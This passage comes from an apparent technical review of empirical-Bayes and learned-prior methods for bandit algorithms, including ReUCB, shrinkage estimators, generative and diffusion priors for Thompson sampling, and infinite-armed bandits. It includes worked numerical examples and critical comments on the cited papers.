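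A wrong distribution at the top can do limited harm if there is a good alternative below it. Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Bayesian Online Model Selection*, choose among M complete bandit algorithms, which may have different priors. In each round, their method draws the arms' means from its own posterior, uses them to estimate how much regret each algorithm has accumulated, and lets the algorithm with the lowest estimate choose the arm. If the best of the M algorithms has regret of at most d·√n, the method's Bayes regret is at most of order d·M·√n + √(Mn), up to logarithms. This bound holds only if the prior at the top is correct.

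Afshar and colleagues then violated that assumption in a simulation with two arms, 5,000 rounds and four versions of Thompson sampling. The true prior means were 0 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but the top-level prior had means of 0 and −0.1 and so favoured the wrong arm. The method recovered from this error when one of the four versions had the correct prior, but it was not competitive when none did. Letting all four versions learn from every reward improved the results in both cases.

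## Learning the prior from the arms of the problem being played

When there are no past tasks, as for the online shop with 5,000 products, the arms of the current problem are the only draws from the prior. A few arms may be too small a sample to estimate the prior well.

### Random-effect bandits

Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Random Effect Bandits*, use a random-effect model, in which each arm's mean is a common centre μ₀ plus a random offset with variance σ₀². Their algorithm, ReUCB, estimates μ₀ from all the rewards, shrinks each arm's average towards this estimate, and adds a margin for uncertainty.

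If arm i has kᵢ pulls and an average reward x̄ᵢ, let pᵢ = 1/(σ₀² + σ²/kᵢ), the precision of x̄ᵢ as an estimate of μ₀. ReUCB computes

μ̂₀ = Σ pᵢ·x̄ᵢ / Σ pᵢ,

wᵢ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²/kᵢ),

μ̂ᵢ = wᵢ·x̄ᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)·μ̂₀,

τᵢ² = wᵢ·σ²/kᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)²/Σ pⱼ.

The first part of τᵢ² is the posterior variance that would remain if μ₀ were known, and the second comes from not knowing μ₀. After one pull of every arm, ReUCB pulls the arm with the highest value of

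μ̂ᵢ + √(a·τᵢ²·log t)

in round t, where a is a tuning constant. Zhu and Kveton recommend a = 1.

In the following example, σ₀² = 0.25, σ² = 1 and a = 1. There have been 21 pulls, so the next round is t = 22. The estimated centre is 0.40.

| Arm | Pulls | Average reward | Weight wᵢ | Estimated mean | Margin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
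| C | 4 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| D | 1 | −0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 1.13 |

ReUCB pulls arm A. Suppose the reward is −0.5. A's average falls to 0.70 and the centre to 0.36, which lowers D's estimated mean from 0.20 to 0.17 even though ReUCB did not pull D. A's upper bound is now 1.08 and B's is 1.13, so ReUCB pulls B next.

An algorithm with the margin √(σ²·log t/kᵢ) but no shrinkage would have pulled B in round 22. The version of UCB1 that Zhu and Kveton use as a baseline has a margin √8 times as large and would have pulled D.

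### The cost of not knowing the centre

For Gaussian rewards, a Gaussian prior and known variances, Zhu and Kveton bound the Bayes regret. With a ≥ 2, the bound is of order

√(K·n·(σ₀² + σ²/K)),

ignoring factors that are logarithmic in n when the variances are fixed. If μ₀ were known, the term σ²/K would disappear. Learning the centre therefore multiplies the leading term by √(1 + σ²/(Kσ₀²)). With 50 arms, σ² = 0.25 and σ₀² = 0.04, as in one of their simulations, this adds 6 per cent. For ten headlines with σ²/σ₀² = 200, it multiplies the term by 4.6.

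An alternative is to give each arm its own wide prior and ignore the common centre. If the uncertainty about the centre has variance V, this replaces σ²/K with V in the bound. Learning the centre therefore gives the smaller bound when V is greater than σ²/K. With 50 arms and a noise variance of 1, this happens when the initial guess of μ₀ has a standard deviation of more than 0.14.

For a = 1, the setting they recommend, the proof gives only a bound of order K·√n. It also requires an initial pull of every arm, which would use half of the shop's 10,000 showings. The estimates can be computed without these pulls, because an arm with no observed rewards has estimated mean μ̂₀ and variance σ₀² + 1/Σ pⱼ.

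### How ReUCB performed

Zhu and Kveton simulated 50 Gaussian arms for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. ReUCB had much lower regret than UCB1, partly because of its narrower margin. It also beat Thompson sampling, which was given the true prior but need not be optimal even then. A version of ReUCB without shrinkage did about as well as Thompson sampling but worse than ReUCB, so sharing data between arms helped too.

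In tests with 0–1 rewards and 20, 50 or 100 arms, ReUCB's lead over UCB1 and over Thompson sampling with a uniform prior grew with the number of arms. ReUCB also had the lowest regret in a test with 128 films as the arms, where the mean rewards came from MovieLens ratings and the noise was simulated.

Another simulation tested wrong priors when the true prior was N(1, 0.04). The regret of Thompson sampling with N(0, 0.04) grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Almost any arm it had tried looked better than the untried ones, so it tended to stay with an early choice. ReUCB avoids this because it learns the prior mean. Even with σ₀² wrongly set to 1, it did about as well as Thompson sampling with the correct prior.

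### Using the same rewards twice

ReUCB uses each arm's rewards twice, first to help compute μ̂₀ and then, combined with μ̂₀, to estimate the arm's mean. This is harmless if the variances are known and the margin includes the uncertainty about the centre.

Arm D in the example shows why. The other three arms give a centre of 0.51 with variance 1/7, so the prior for D is N(0.51, 0.39). Updating this on D's single reward of −0.6 gives a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.28, the same values that ReUCB computes from all four arms. Zhu and Kveton prove that, in general, μ̂ᵢ and τᵢ² in the Gaussian case are the posterior mean and variance under a flat hyperprior on μ₀.

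A plug-in algorithm that treats μ̂₀ as the true centre would use a variance of 0.20 for D instead of 0.28. It would be overconfident, mostly about the arms with the fewest pulls.

The estimate of σ₀² has no such safeguard. ReUCB treats it as exact, although it depends on the same few arms.

### Too few arms to estimate the variance

With few arms, subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the arms' averages often gives a negative estimate of σ₀², which the algorithm has to set to zero. The table shows how often this happens with a Gaussian prior, σ₀² = 0.25, a known noise variance of 1 and the same number of pulls for every arm.

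| Arms | One pull per arm | Four pulls per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51% | 32% |
| 10 | 38% | 12% |
| 50 | 16% | 0.1% |

If the variance estimate is zero, every weight wᵢ is zero, and all arms have the same estimated mean and the same margin. ReUCB may break ties by any fixed rule, such as taking the first arm on the list, and would then keep pulling that arm until the estimate became positive. Breaking ties at random would keep the algorithm exploring, but the rewards would not influence which arms it tried. A small positive estimate is also risky, because it makes the margins narrow, and the algorithm may settle on the first arm that looks better than average.

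ReUCB's variance estimator may have avoided this problem by accident. Zhu and Kveton call it unbiased, but the formula they print does not subtract the noise variance. After one pull per arm, its expected value is σ₀² + σ², which in their first simulation is 0.29 instead of the true prior variance of 0.04. The formula also needs no estimate of σ², which cannot be obtained until some arm has been pulled twice. In their simulations, estimating both variances did not raise the regret. If they used the printed formula, this shows that ReUCB still performs well when the prior is too wide, but not that it does so when the variance estimate is near zero.

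Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019), in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, correct the posterior variance instead. Let s² be the noise variance of each arm's average, and x̄ the average over arms. They shrink each arm's average towards x̄ by the fraction

ξ = s²·(K − 3)/Σ(x̄ⱼ − x̄)², or 1 if this is larger.

The usual posterior variance is (1 − ξ)·s², which is zero when ξ = 1. They add two terms:

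(1 − ξ)·s² + ξ·s²/K + 2ξ²·(x̄ᵢ − x̄)²/(K − 3).

The second term allows for error in the estimated centre and the third for error in the estimated spread. The formula needs at least four arms, but it keeps the variance above zero even when the arms appear identical.

They also ran simulations based on 17 Facebook experiments with between 3 and 72 arms. Fitting a Beta prior to the arms typically lowered Thompson sampling's median regret by about 10 per cent, but raised it by a few per cent in three experiments. In separate tests of estimation accuracy, about ten arms were enough for most of the gain. Shrinkage made estimates more accurate for most arms but less accurate for some extreme ones, and the best arm is often extreme. *Valuing Winners* (2026) also warns that shrinkage can underestimate an arm that is far better than the rest.

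### When good arms get most of the pulls

A bandit algorithm pulls good arms more often, so the average of all its rewards overstates the centre of the prior. In the four-arm example, the average of the 21 rewards is 0.54, while μ̂₀ is 0.40. If arm A receives nearly all later pulls, the average will approach A's mean. ReUCB limits this effect because pᵢ cannot exceed 1/σ₀², however often it pulls arm i.

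Its variance estimator has no such limit. It measures each arm's squared distance from the plain average and weights it by the number of pulls. Once one arm has nearly all the pulls, the estimate is close to half the average squared gap between that arm and the others, again weighted by pulls. For two arms chosen at random, half the expected squared gap between their means is σ₀². But the arm with most of the pulls is usually among the best, so its gaps to the others are not typical. The likelihood-based estimators of Adusumilli and colleagues remain valid under such sampling.

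### Several bandits at once

One way to get a larger sample is to run several bandits side by side. *Empirical Bayesian Multi-Bandit Learning* does this for rewards that depend on features of the customer or situation. Suppose ten shops choose among the same five offers. An offer's expected reward is a weighted sum of the customer's d features, and the weights differ by offer and shop. For a given offer, the weight vector θⱼ in shop j comes from a Gaussian prior N(θ₀, Σ). The algorithm learns a separate prior for each offer, using only that offer's data from the ten shops.

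For one offer, let Xⱼ contain the features from the rounds in which shop j chose it, one row per round, and let yⱼ contain the rewards. Estimation has three steps:

1. For each shop, express the posterior mean of θⱼ in terms of the unknown centre θ₀: Cⱼ·(Xⱼᵀyⱼ + σ²Σ⁻¹θ₀), where Cⱼ = (XⱼᵀXⱼ + σ²Σ⁻¹)⁻¹.
2. Estimate θ₀ from all shops together, with more weight on shops whose data are more informative. A very wide Gaussian hyperprior keeps this estimate stable.
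3. Insert the estimate into the formula from step 1, and add the uncertainty about θ₀ to the posterior covariance.

With a single constant feature and a flat hyperprior, these steps reduce to the ReUCB formulas, with shops in place of arms.

The covariance Σ is also unknown. The method fits each shop's coefficients by least squares and computes their sample covariance across shops. It then sets every entry smaller than a threshold to zero, because with few shops many small covariances are noise. Each entry is the covariance of two coefficients, so thresholding removes weak links between coefficients, not between shops.

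Thresholding does not correct for noise in the fitted coefficients, which inflates their variances. The paper cites a consistency result that requires log d to be small relative to the number of bandits. That result concerns the covariance of the vectors used to compute the sample covariance. Here those vectors are noisy estimates of the coefficients, so the result applies to Σ only once each shop has enough data on each offer to make the noise negligible.

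The method has two versions. EBMTS draws the coefficients from their posterior, with the standard deviations multiplied by a√(log t), and chooses the offer with the highest predicted reward. EBMUCB adds the same multiple of the prediction's standard deviation to each offer's predicted reward and chooses the offer with the highest total. Both use a = 0.1 in the experiments, so the multiple is only about 0.3 after 10,000 rounds, and the tested algorithms explore much less than ordinary Thompson sampling or the versions covered by the theory.

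### A guarantee for fixed coefficients

The regret bounds are frequentist: they hold for any fixed coefficients of limited size, instead of on average over the prior. With m bandits, T rounds in total and nⱼ rounds in bandit j, the regret of EBMUCB is at most of order

d^(3/2)·√(T·K·log(T/δ)·(Σⱼ log nⱼ + d·log m)),

plus a term proportional to δ, the failure probability allowed for each estimate. The bound for EBMTS is larger by a factor of √(d·log T). The features must be bounded, all arms must have the same noise variance, and the eigenvalues of Σ must lie between fixed positive limits.

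In these bounds, the sum over bandits is the regret from learning each bandit's own coefficients, and d·log m is the regret from learning the centres. The second part looks small because the stated order treats m as fixed and leaves out a term in the confidence multiplier that grows in proportion to m. Even without that term, the dependence on T, K and m is no better than for separate bandits, so the theorem does not show that sharing data reduces regret. The proof also uses the true Σ and does not cover the thresholded estimate.

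### Tests with a data-poor bandit

The main simulation had ten bandits, five arms and three features, with 100 repetitions. EBMTS and EBMUCB had clearly lower regret than LinTS, LinUCB and OLSBandit, which learn each bandit separately. They also beat RMBandit, which shares data but assumes that bandits differ in only a few coefficients. They did so even when that assumption was true.

In a second setting, one bandit received a tenth as many customers as each of the others, or about 1 per cent of the total. EBMTS and EBMUCB again had the lowest regret, both overall and for that bandit. One would expect a shared prior to help most here, since nearly all the information comes from the other nine bandits. The two algorithms had similar average regret, but EBMUCB's varied less between runs.

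The algorithms also beat all four baselines on problems built from real data about robot movements, the activities of older people, film ratings and handwritten letters. In three of these, the experimenters generated the bandits' coefficients from distributions fitted to the data, so the bandits shared a prior by construction. Only the activity data had naturally separate tasks, and each of its 16 recordings served as a bandit. The baselines did not include hierarchical Thompson sampling, which Hong and colleagues designed for related bandits with a given covariance, so the experiments did not measure how much estimating the covariance helps.

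### Groups of coefficients in one model

Even a single bandit with few arms may have many parameters. In *Bayesian Meta-Prior Learning Using Empirical Bayes*, Nabi, Nassif and colleagues (2020) studied an Amazon message with four components, such as an image and a title. Each component had two or three options, giving 24 possible messages. Their model has one coefficient for each option and one for each pair of options from different components. The sum of the coefficients for the options and pairs in a message determines the probability of a purchase.

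In past experiments, the coefficients for pairs had clustered more closely around zero. Nabi and colleagues therefore give each group its own prior, N(0, v). They start with N(0, 1) for all coefficients, collect data by showing the messages at random, and estimate v for each group as the average of

(posterior mean)² − (posterior variance).

They then restart the model with the new priors and retrain it on the same data. Because the messages in this phase are random, good ones are not shown more often than bad ones.

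The number of coefficients in a group limits how accurately their prior variance can be estimated. The message has nine coefficients for single options and 30 for pairs. Even if the nine were known exactly, the estimate of their variance would have a standard error of about 47 per cent of the true value.

The formula is also wrong for posterior means under N(0, 1), which are already shrunk towards zero, although it would be correct for unbiased estimates of the coefficients. If the true v is 0.25 and each coefficient's data have a noise variance of 1, the posterior variance is 0.5 and the average squared posterior mean is 0.31, so the formula gives −0.19 for v. Posterior moment matching adds the posterior variance instead of subtracting it. This gives 0.81 as the next guess, and repeating the step leads to 0.25. With a noise variance of 0.01 the original formula gives 0.245, so the error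 matters mainly when data are scarce, which is when a good prior is most useful.

Nabi and colleagues got negative estimates in a simulation that used census data to predict people's incomes. After the first 5,027 records, they resampled the data and trained on it repeatedly until the estimates became positive, which took eight rounds. This makes the model treat one data set as eight. In the example above, the same procedure would raise the estimate from −0.19 to about 0.88, more than three times the true value. The learned priors still gave better predictions than N(0, 1) and than priors with both variances set to 5, 0.1 or 0.01, of which 0.01 was by far the worst.

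The bandit's regret bound has the same order with a learned prior as with N(0, 1), but its constant tends to infinity as the smallest prior variance approaches zero. Nabi and colleagues suggest waiting for more data or setting a minimum variance.

Amazon ran three live tests. In the first, the bandit with learned priors levelled off after five time units, compared with eight for the bandit with N(0, 1) priors, and both ended with the same success rate. In the second, which was shorter and had less traffic, the bandit with learned priors beat Amazon's existing algorithm with a p-value of 0.05, compared with 0.11 for the N(0, 1) bandit, but the difference between the two bandits was not significant. In the third, which had about twice the traffic and ran for 54 time units, the two bandits performed almost identically.

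## Training a generative model or a policy on past tasks

Nearly all the priors so far have had a simple form, such as a Gaussian with an unknown mean. Such a form fits badly when an arm's expected reward depends on the wording of a headline, or when the means of 200 arms are related in a complicated way. A neural network trained on records of many past tasks can learn to predict an arm's future rewards or to generate plausible sets of arm means. Thompson sampling can use either kind of network in place of the prior. The records can also be used to test and tune a bandit algorithm directly, without modelling the prior.

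### Generating the missing rewards

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, picture a task as a table with one row per arm and one column per round. Each cell holds the reward that the arm would give in that round, and the algorithm has seen only a few of them. With the complete table, one could simply pick the row with the highest average. The algorithm fills in the missing cells with a sequence model, which gives the probabilities of an arm's next reward based on the arm's features (such as its headline) and its earlier rewards:

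1. Before the task, train the model on past arms to minimise its log loss, the sum of −log(probability that the model gave to the reward that came next).
2. In each round, draw a next reward for each arm from the model, add it to the arm's history, draw the one after that, and continue until the row is full.
3. Average the observed and generated rewards in each row.
4. Pull the arm with the highest average.
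5. Discard the generated rewards, record the real one, and return to step 2.

No step mentions a prior, but this is a form of Thompson sampling. Suppose the rewards are 0 or 1 and, after s successes and f failures, the model predicts a success with probability

(α + s)/(α + β + s + f),

the posterior mean under a Beta(α, β) prior. With α = β = 1 and one click in two showings, the prediction is 0.5. If the model then generates a click, its next prediction rises to 0.6, so it generates two clicks in a row with probability 0.3. One gets the same figure by drawing a click rate μ from the posterior, Beta(2, 2), and then simulating two visitors with that rate, because E[μ²] = 0.3. The two procedures agree for sequences of any length, since multiplying the successive predictions gives the posterior average of the sequence's probability. Generating a long row is therefore equivalent to drawing μ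 from the posterior and simulating many visitors, and the row's average is close to μ. Ordinary Thompson sampling draws μ directly.

Training the model fits the prior. For the Beta model, the log loss on past arms is minus the logarithm of their marginal likelihood, so choosing α and β to minimise this loss is empirical Bayes. A network can also compute α and β from the headline, or replace the Beta formula.

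The algorithm has to generate many rewards and feed each one back into the history. Suppose it has already learned that two arms have success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. If it generated a single reward for each and pulled the arm with the higher one, breaking ties at random, it would keep pulling the worse arm in 45 per cent of rounds forever. If it generated many rewards without feeding them back, their average would be the current prediction, so it would always pull the arm with the highest predicted reward. Cai and colleagues tested both shortcuts with the same trained model, and both performed poorly. They also cite a 2026 method by Tan and colleagues that explores with TabPFN, a network pretrained for tabular data, and estimates uncertainty from subsamples instead of generated rewards.

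### Regret and prediction loss

Let ε be the trained model's expected log loss on one arm's n rewards, minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the arms are independent and the order of an arm's rewards carries no information, Cai and colleagues prove that

BR(n)/n ≤ √(K·log K/(2n)) + √(K·ε/2).

The first term bounds the per-round regret of Thompson sampling with the true prior. The second is a penalty for imperfect prediction, and it does not shrink as the number of rounds grows.

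The proof treats the trained model as a simulator of bandit tasks. Regret per round lies between 0 and 1, so any algorithm's average regret per round in the simulator differs from that in reality by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of reward tables. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by √(K·ε/2). In the simulator, the algorithm is exact Thompson sampling, so the first term bounds its regret there. The argument holds even though the algorithm chooses which rewards to see, because an arm's true rewards have the same distribution in whatever order the algorithm uncovers them.

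If only the prior is wrong, ε is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true prior and the learned one, which is the average, under the true prior, of the logarithm of the true density divided by the learned density. For example, if the log-odds of ten headlines' click rates come from a Gaussian whose estimated mean is off by a tenth of its standard deviation, the divergence is 0.005 per headline and the penalty is 0.16 per round, however long the task lasts. In this example, the total variation bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, expressed per round, exceeds 1 by the fourth round. In their worst case, the loss per round grows with n, but there are so many arms that the first term of the new bound is already above 1.

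The new bound is still hard to use as a numerical guarantee. To keep the penalty below 0.05 with ten arms, ε must be below 0.0005 over an arm's whole row, or an average of one millionth per prediction if the row has 500 rewards. Outside simulations, the lowest possible loss is also unknown, so one can compare two models by their loss on held-out arms but cannot calculate the penalty for either.

In general, this algorithm cannot avoid a lasting penalty. In an example by Cai and colleagues, a safe arm succeeds half the time, and a risky arm has a success probability of 0.75 or 0.25 with equal chances. The trained model gives the value 0.75 a probability of only 1/n². With one arm of each kind and 1,000 rounds, the algorithm has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever trying the risky arm, and it loses about 0.125 per round on average. Thompson sampling would eventually recover with a fixed prior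 that gives the truth some probability, but the learned prior in this example gets worse as n grows. The example confirms that the loss can persist, but it is little evidence of whether the bound predicts the size of the loss accurately, because the penalty term here is about 1.8, which is more than the largest possible loss.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, extend the method to problems in which the best arm depends on the user. Their algorithm also generates the features of future users, fits a policy (a rule that assigns an arm to each user) to the completed table, and applies it to the current user. Any fitting procedure is allowed, including one with fairness or budget constraints. Regret is measured against the policy that the same procedure would fit to the complete real table, and per round it is at most

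√(K·H/(2n)) + √(2·ε_all),

where ε_all is the excess loss summed over all arms. H is the entropy of the fitted policy's choices for the n users, given their features and any information about the arms, such as headlines. It is low if this information already makes clear which arm suits whom. With two arms and a linear rule based on d features, H is at most of order d·log n. The penalty again does not vanish with more rounds, and for the same total excess loss it is twice as large as in the earlier bound. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of user features is known.

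### Tests on simulated arms and news headlines

In a simulation by Cai and colleagues, click rates came from a mixture of two Beta distributions that depended on two features of the arm. After training on 2,500 arms, a flexible network had nearly the same average regret over 500 ten-arm tasks as Thompson sampling with the true prior. Models limited to a single Beta distribution did worse.

The second test used Microsoft news data, with 9,122 articles for training and 2,280 held out. The network used DistilBERT, a small language model, to process the headlines. The versions that used headlines had the lowest regret, but it was only modestly lower than that of Thompson sampling with a uniform prior. Cai and colleagues had shifted the click rates to centre on 0.5, which suits a uniform prior and may have narrowed the gap. For held-out articles, intervals based on the generated rewards contained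 the true click rate as often as intended. Intervals from an ensemble of 50 networks contained it far less often than intended, probably because disagreement among the networks reflects uncertainty about the average click rate of articles with similar headlines, but not how much individual articles differ from that average.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 500 simulated tasks and 500 based on the news data, each with ten arms and 500 rounds. It had clearly lower regret than LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling, two standard linear algorithms that used no past data. It also beat three simpler rules that used the same trained network, so both the training data and the generated rewards helped.

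Generating rewards takes a lot of computation. Cai and colleagues stopped after 500 rewards per arm and found little benefit in generating more. With ten arms, this still requires 5,000 predictions per round.

### Diffusion models as priors

A diffusion model can represent complicated patterns among the arms' means. Training starts with the vector of arm means from each past task and adds Gaussian noise in many small stages until almost nothing of the original remains. A network learns to estimate the original vector from a noisy one. To generate a new vector, the model starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove noise stage by stage.

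Hsieh, Kveton and colleagues (2023) introduced diffusion models as priors for bandits in *Thompson Sampling with Diffusion Generative Prior*. Exact draws from the posterior are infeasible, so they steer each denoising stage towards the data. For an arm already pulled, they average the model's draw with a suitably noisy copy of the arm's observed mean reward, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. For an arm without data, they keep the model's draw. Since the network takes the values for all arms as input at the next stage, data on one arm can still affect the others.

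Kveton, Oreshkin and colleagues (2024), in *Online Posterior Sampling with a Diffusion Prior*, extend the approach to rewards that depend on features, where the unknowns are coefficients. For a single coefficient θ, the noisy value at a given stage is √ρ·θ + √(1−ρ)·noise, where ρ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise builds up. Suppose the data alone give an estimate θ̄ with variance s², and the network predicts the next, less noisy value to be p with variance v. The algorithm draws that value from a Gaussian with

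variance = 1/(1/v + 1/(ρs²)),

mean = variance · [p/v + √ρ·θ̄/(ρs²)].

This is the Gaussian update from the first section, with the estimate rescaled to the noise level of the stage. For example, if ρ = 0.25, θ̄ = 0.8 and s² = 0.24, the rescaled estimate is 0.4 with variance 0.06. If the network predicts 0.1 with variance 0.03, the draw has mean 0.2 and variance 0.02. For 0–1 rewards, the algorithm uses a Gaussian approximation around the most probable value.

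The formula treats the noisy value divided by √ρ as if it were θ. At ρ = 0.25, this ignores noise with a standard deviation of 1.7. The error disappears in the last stages, but the formula overstates how informative the data are about the noisy value in the early ones. Kveton and colleagues prove that the draws converge to the true coefficients as data accumulate in every direction. They do not prove a regret bound, and a bandit algorithm that neglects some arms may never collect such data.

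In experiments, diffusion priors helped most when the arms' means had a complicated structure. One problem from Hsieh and colleagues has 200 items in groups of five. Popular items are usually good but never the best. Most niche items are poor, but the few that suit the customer are excellent. A Gaussian prior cannot represent this split. On this problem and a maze-routing problem, the diffusion prior had about half the regret of the best alternative. Its advantage was much smaller on a bidding problem based on data from 1,352 advertising slots, where each slot was a task and the arms were bid prices. A mixture of Gaussians also fitted that problem well.

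Past tasks rarely reveal the exact arm means, so Hsieh and colleagues also trained on noisy records with half the entries missing. Their procedure, which resembles the EM algorithm, repeatedly samples complete vectors of arm means from the current model given the records and retrains the network on them. The diffusion prior still had the lowest regret of the methods tested, but its regret rose sharply when they removed either this procedure or a separate step that calibrates the model's variances.

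Kveton and colleagues trained a diffusion prior on 10,000 exact draws from the true prior and used 100 stages. In one simulated problem, increasing the number of stages from one to 50 reduced regret from 26 to 15. A hundred runs took 12 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for a Gaussian prior. With few training samples or few stages, the diffusion prior did no better than a Gaussian one. Hsieh and colleagues warn that it may do badly when trained on limited data because the algorithm, like any plug-in method, treats the trained model as exact.

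### Tuning an algorithm on past tasks

Hsu, Kveton and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Regret Minimization*, choose the algorithm that performs best on sampled tasks instead of learning a prior. They tune a single number γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the confidence margin in UCB1 or the posterior standard deviation in Thompson sampling. The standard algorithms have γ = 1, and smaller values reduce exploration.

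Simulated regret is noisy, so they look for the best γ with a ternary search:

1. Take the two values that divide the current range into thirds.
2. Run the algorithm with each value on sampled tasks and compare the average regrets.
3. Remove the outer third next to the worse value, and return to step 1 with more runs.

If regret falls steadily up to the best γ and rises steadily after it, the chance of missing that value by more than a chosen tolerance falls exponentially with the number of runs. The table shows the Bayes regret for two problems with 0–1 rewards. The first has two arms with means 0.6 and 0.4 in random order and lasts 200 rounds.

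| Problem | Algorithm | Untuned | 50 runs | 200 runs | 1,000 runs | Best γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | UCB1 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| First | Thompson sampling | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Second | UCB1 | 354.4 | 63.6 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 47.2 |
| Second | Thompson sampling | 46.1 | 74.9 | 42.9 | 36.4 | 33.8 |

UCB1 gains the most from tuning because its margin is set for the worst case. On the second problem, tuning with only 50 runs made Thompson sampling much worse. With so few runs and the recommended schedule, the first comparison tries each value only about once, and a mistake there permanently removes a third of the range.

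Another approach is to train a network to choose the arm directly. Cai and colleagues compared their method, which trains a network to predict rewards, with a network trained to predict the best arm from the rewards so far. The two performed similarly after training on 2,500 arms, but with only 25 arms, predicting rewards worked much better. They suggest that the identity of the best arm carries less information than the rewards of every arm. *Meta-Learning Adversarial Bandits* (2022) instead tunes an algorithm's starting point and settings from task to task, for rewards that need not follow any fixed distribution.

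### Records needed and unfamiliar tasks

Tuning γ requires the least training data because γ is a single number. Tuning changes how much the algorithm explores but gives it no information about which headlines look promising. It also requires either a simulator or records of the reward every arm would have given in every round, which ordinary bandit logs lack. One solution is to train a sequence model on the logs and tune γ in the resulting simulator. The penalty √(K·ε/2) applies to any algorithm, so it also bounds how far the tuned algorithm's real regret can exceed its simulated regret.

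Sequence models can learn directly from rewards, but Cai and colleagues assume that each past arm has a complete row of rewards. For incomplete rows, they suggest resampling the observed rewards with replacement. If a bandit algorithm collected those rewards, the arms' averages are biased, and the resampled rows have the same bias. Cai and colleagues leave open how well their method works on such data.

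All the regret results above are averages over tasks like those in the training data. Suppose a sequence model has learned the prior Beta(20, 180), and a new kind of headline has a click rate of 0.3. After 30 clicks in 100 showings, the model's prediction has risen to only 50/300, or about 0.17. If an old headline has a known rate of 0.2, the algorithm may take a very long time to show the new one 100 times. A flexible network offers even less assurance, because its predictions can be arbitrary for reward histories unlike any in the training data. With a diffusion prior, enough data on every coefficient would correct the error, but the algorithm must first collect that data.

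A tuned UCB1 is less exposed to this failure, since it tries every arm and estimates each arm's mean from that arm's own rewards, but it loses much of its worst-case protection. In the first of the two problems, the best γ for UCB1 was about 0.3. With this value, the bound on the chance that an arm's average misses its true mean by more than the margin weakens from 2/n⁴ to 2/n^0.36, which is 0.30 for 200 rounds. This margin may be adequate when the arms' means always differ by 0.2, but with smaller gaps the algorithm can settle on the wrong arm.

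If a sequence model's log loss on a new task is well above its log loss on held-out past arms, the new task may differ from the past ones. The algorithm can calculate this loss only for arms it pulls, so it needs to pull every arm a few times to detect the problem.

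## Unlimited arms: estimating how common good arms are

When there are more arms than rounds, an algorithm cannot try them all and must choose when to stop trying new ones. A good stopping point depends on how common very good arms are in the reservoir distribution, the prior from which each new arm's mean is drawn. The algorithm must either be given this information or estimate it.

### The tail exponent

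For the newcomer choosing among restaurants, the upper end of the reservoir distribution determines how long to search. The rest of the distribution affects only how much reward the newcomer gives up on each trial.

Let μ* be the highest mean that the reservoir can produce. The tail exponent β describes how the supply of arms thins out near μ*:

P(a new arm's mean is within x of μ*) ≈ c·x^β for small x.

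Suk and Kim (2025), in *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits*, call a reservoir β-regular if the probability that a new arm comes within x of the best always lies between two fixed multiples of x^β. A uniform distribution has β = 1. If the probability is exactly x^β, the chance that a new arm comes within 0.1 of the best is 32 per cent for β = ½, 10 per cent for β = 1 and 0.1 per cent for β = 3.

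Suppose for now that one pull reveals an arm's mean. Trying M arms costs regret in proportion to M. The best of them will be about M^(−1/β) below μ*, since a new arm comes that close with probability of about 1/M. Keeping it for n rounds therefore costs about n·M^(−1/β). The total, M + n·M^(−1/β), has its smallest order when the two terms are equal, which gives

M = n^(β/(β+1)), with regret of the same order.

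With 400 evenings, the newcomer should try about 7 restaurants if β = ½, 20 if β = 1 and 89 if β = 3.

Using the wrong value of β can greatly increase regret. Over 10,000 rounds with β = 1, the formula gives 100 arms to try and a regret of about 200. An algorithm that assumes β = 3 tries 1,000 arms and has a regret of about 1,010. The opposite mistake does less harm in this example. If β is really 3, trying 100 arms instead of 1,000 raises regret from about 2,000 to 2,250.

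Noise changes the order of regret only when good arms are common. With ordinary noise, it takes about 1/x² pulls to recognise that an arm is x below the best. Each pull loses x, so the arm adds about 1/x to the regret. If β is above 1, the average of 1/x over the reservoir is finite, and the order of regret stays the same up to logarithms. If β is below 1, nearly optimal arms are so common that telling them apart becomes the main source of regret, which rises to order √n.

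This extra regret disappears if the best arms always give the maximum reward. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and μ* = 1, an arm with mean 1 − x has a noise variance of at most x, so about 1/x pulls are enough to detect the gap, and each arm adds a constant amount of regret. Suk and Kim prove regret of order n^(β/(β+1)), up to logarithmic factors, for every β in this case. Their algorithms also handle means that change over time, but they require β to set the number of arms to draw.

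### Rules for a known reservoir

*Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms* (Berry, Chen and colleagues, 1997) studies 0–1 rewards with each arm's success probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its lower bound on failures assumes that the algorithm tries C arms once each and is then told which is best. The trials fail half the time on average, and the best of C arms has an expected failure probability of 1/(C + 1). The expected number of failures in n rounds is therefore at least about C/2 + n/C. This is smallest at C = √(2n), where it equals √(2n), or about 141 failures in 10,000 rounds.

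One of their rules comes close without ever returning to an earlier arm:

1. Pull an arm until it fails, then move to a new one.
2. If an arm succeeds √n times in a row, keep it for all remaining rounds.

A new arm produces r successes in a row with probability 1/(r + 1), so the search takes about √n failures. The arm it finds has a failure probability of about 1/√n, which adds about √n more failures. The total is about 2√n, or 200 failures in 10,000 rounds. Switching arms after every failure would produce about n/ln n failures, or nearly 1,100.

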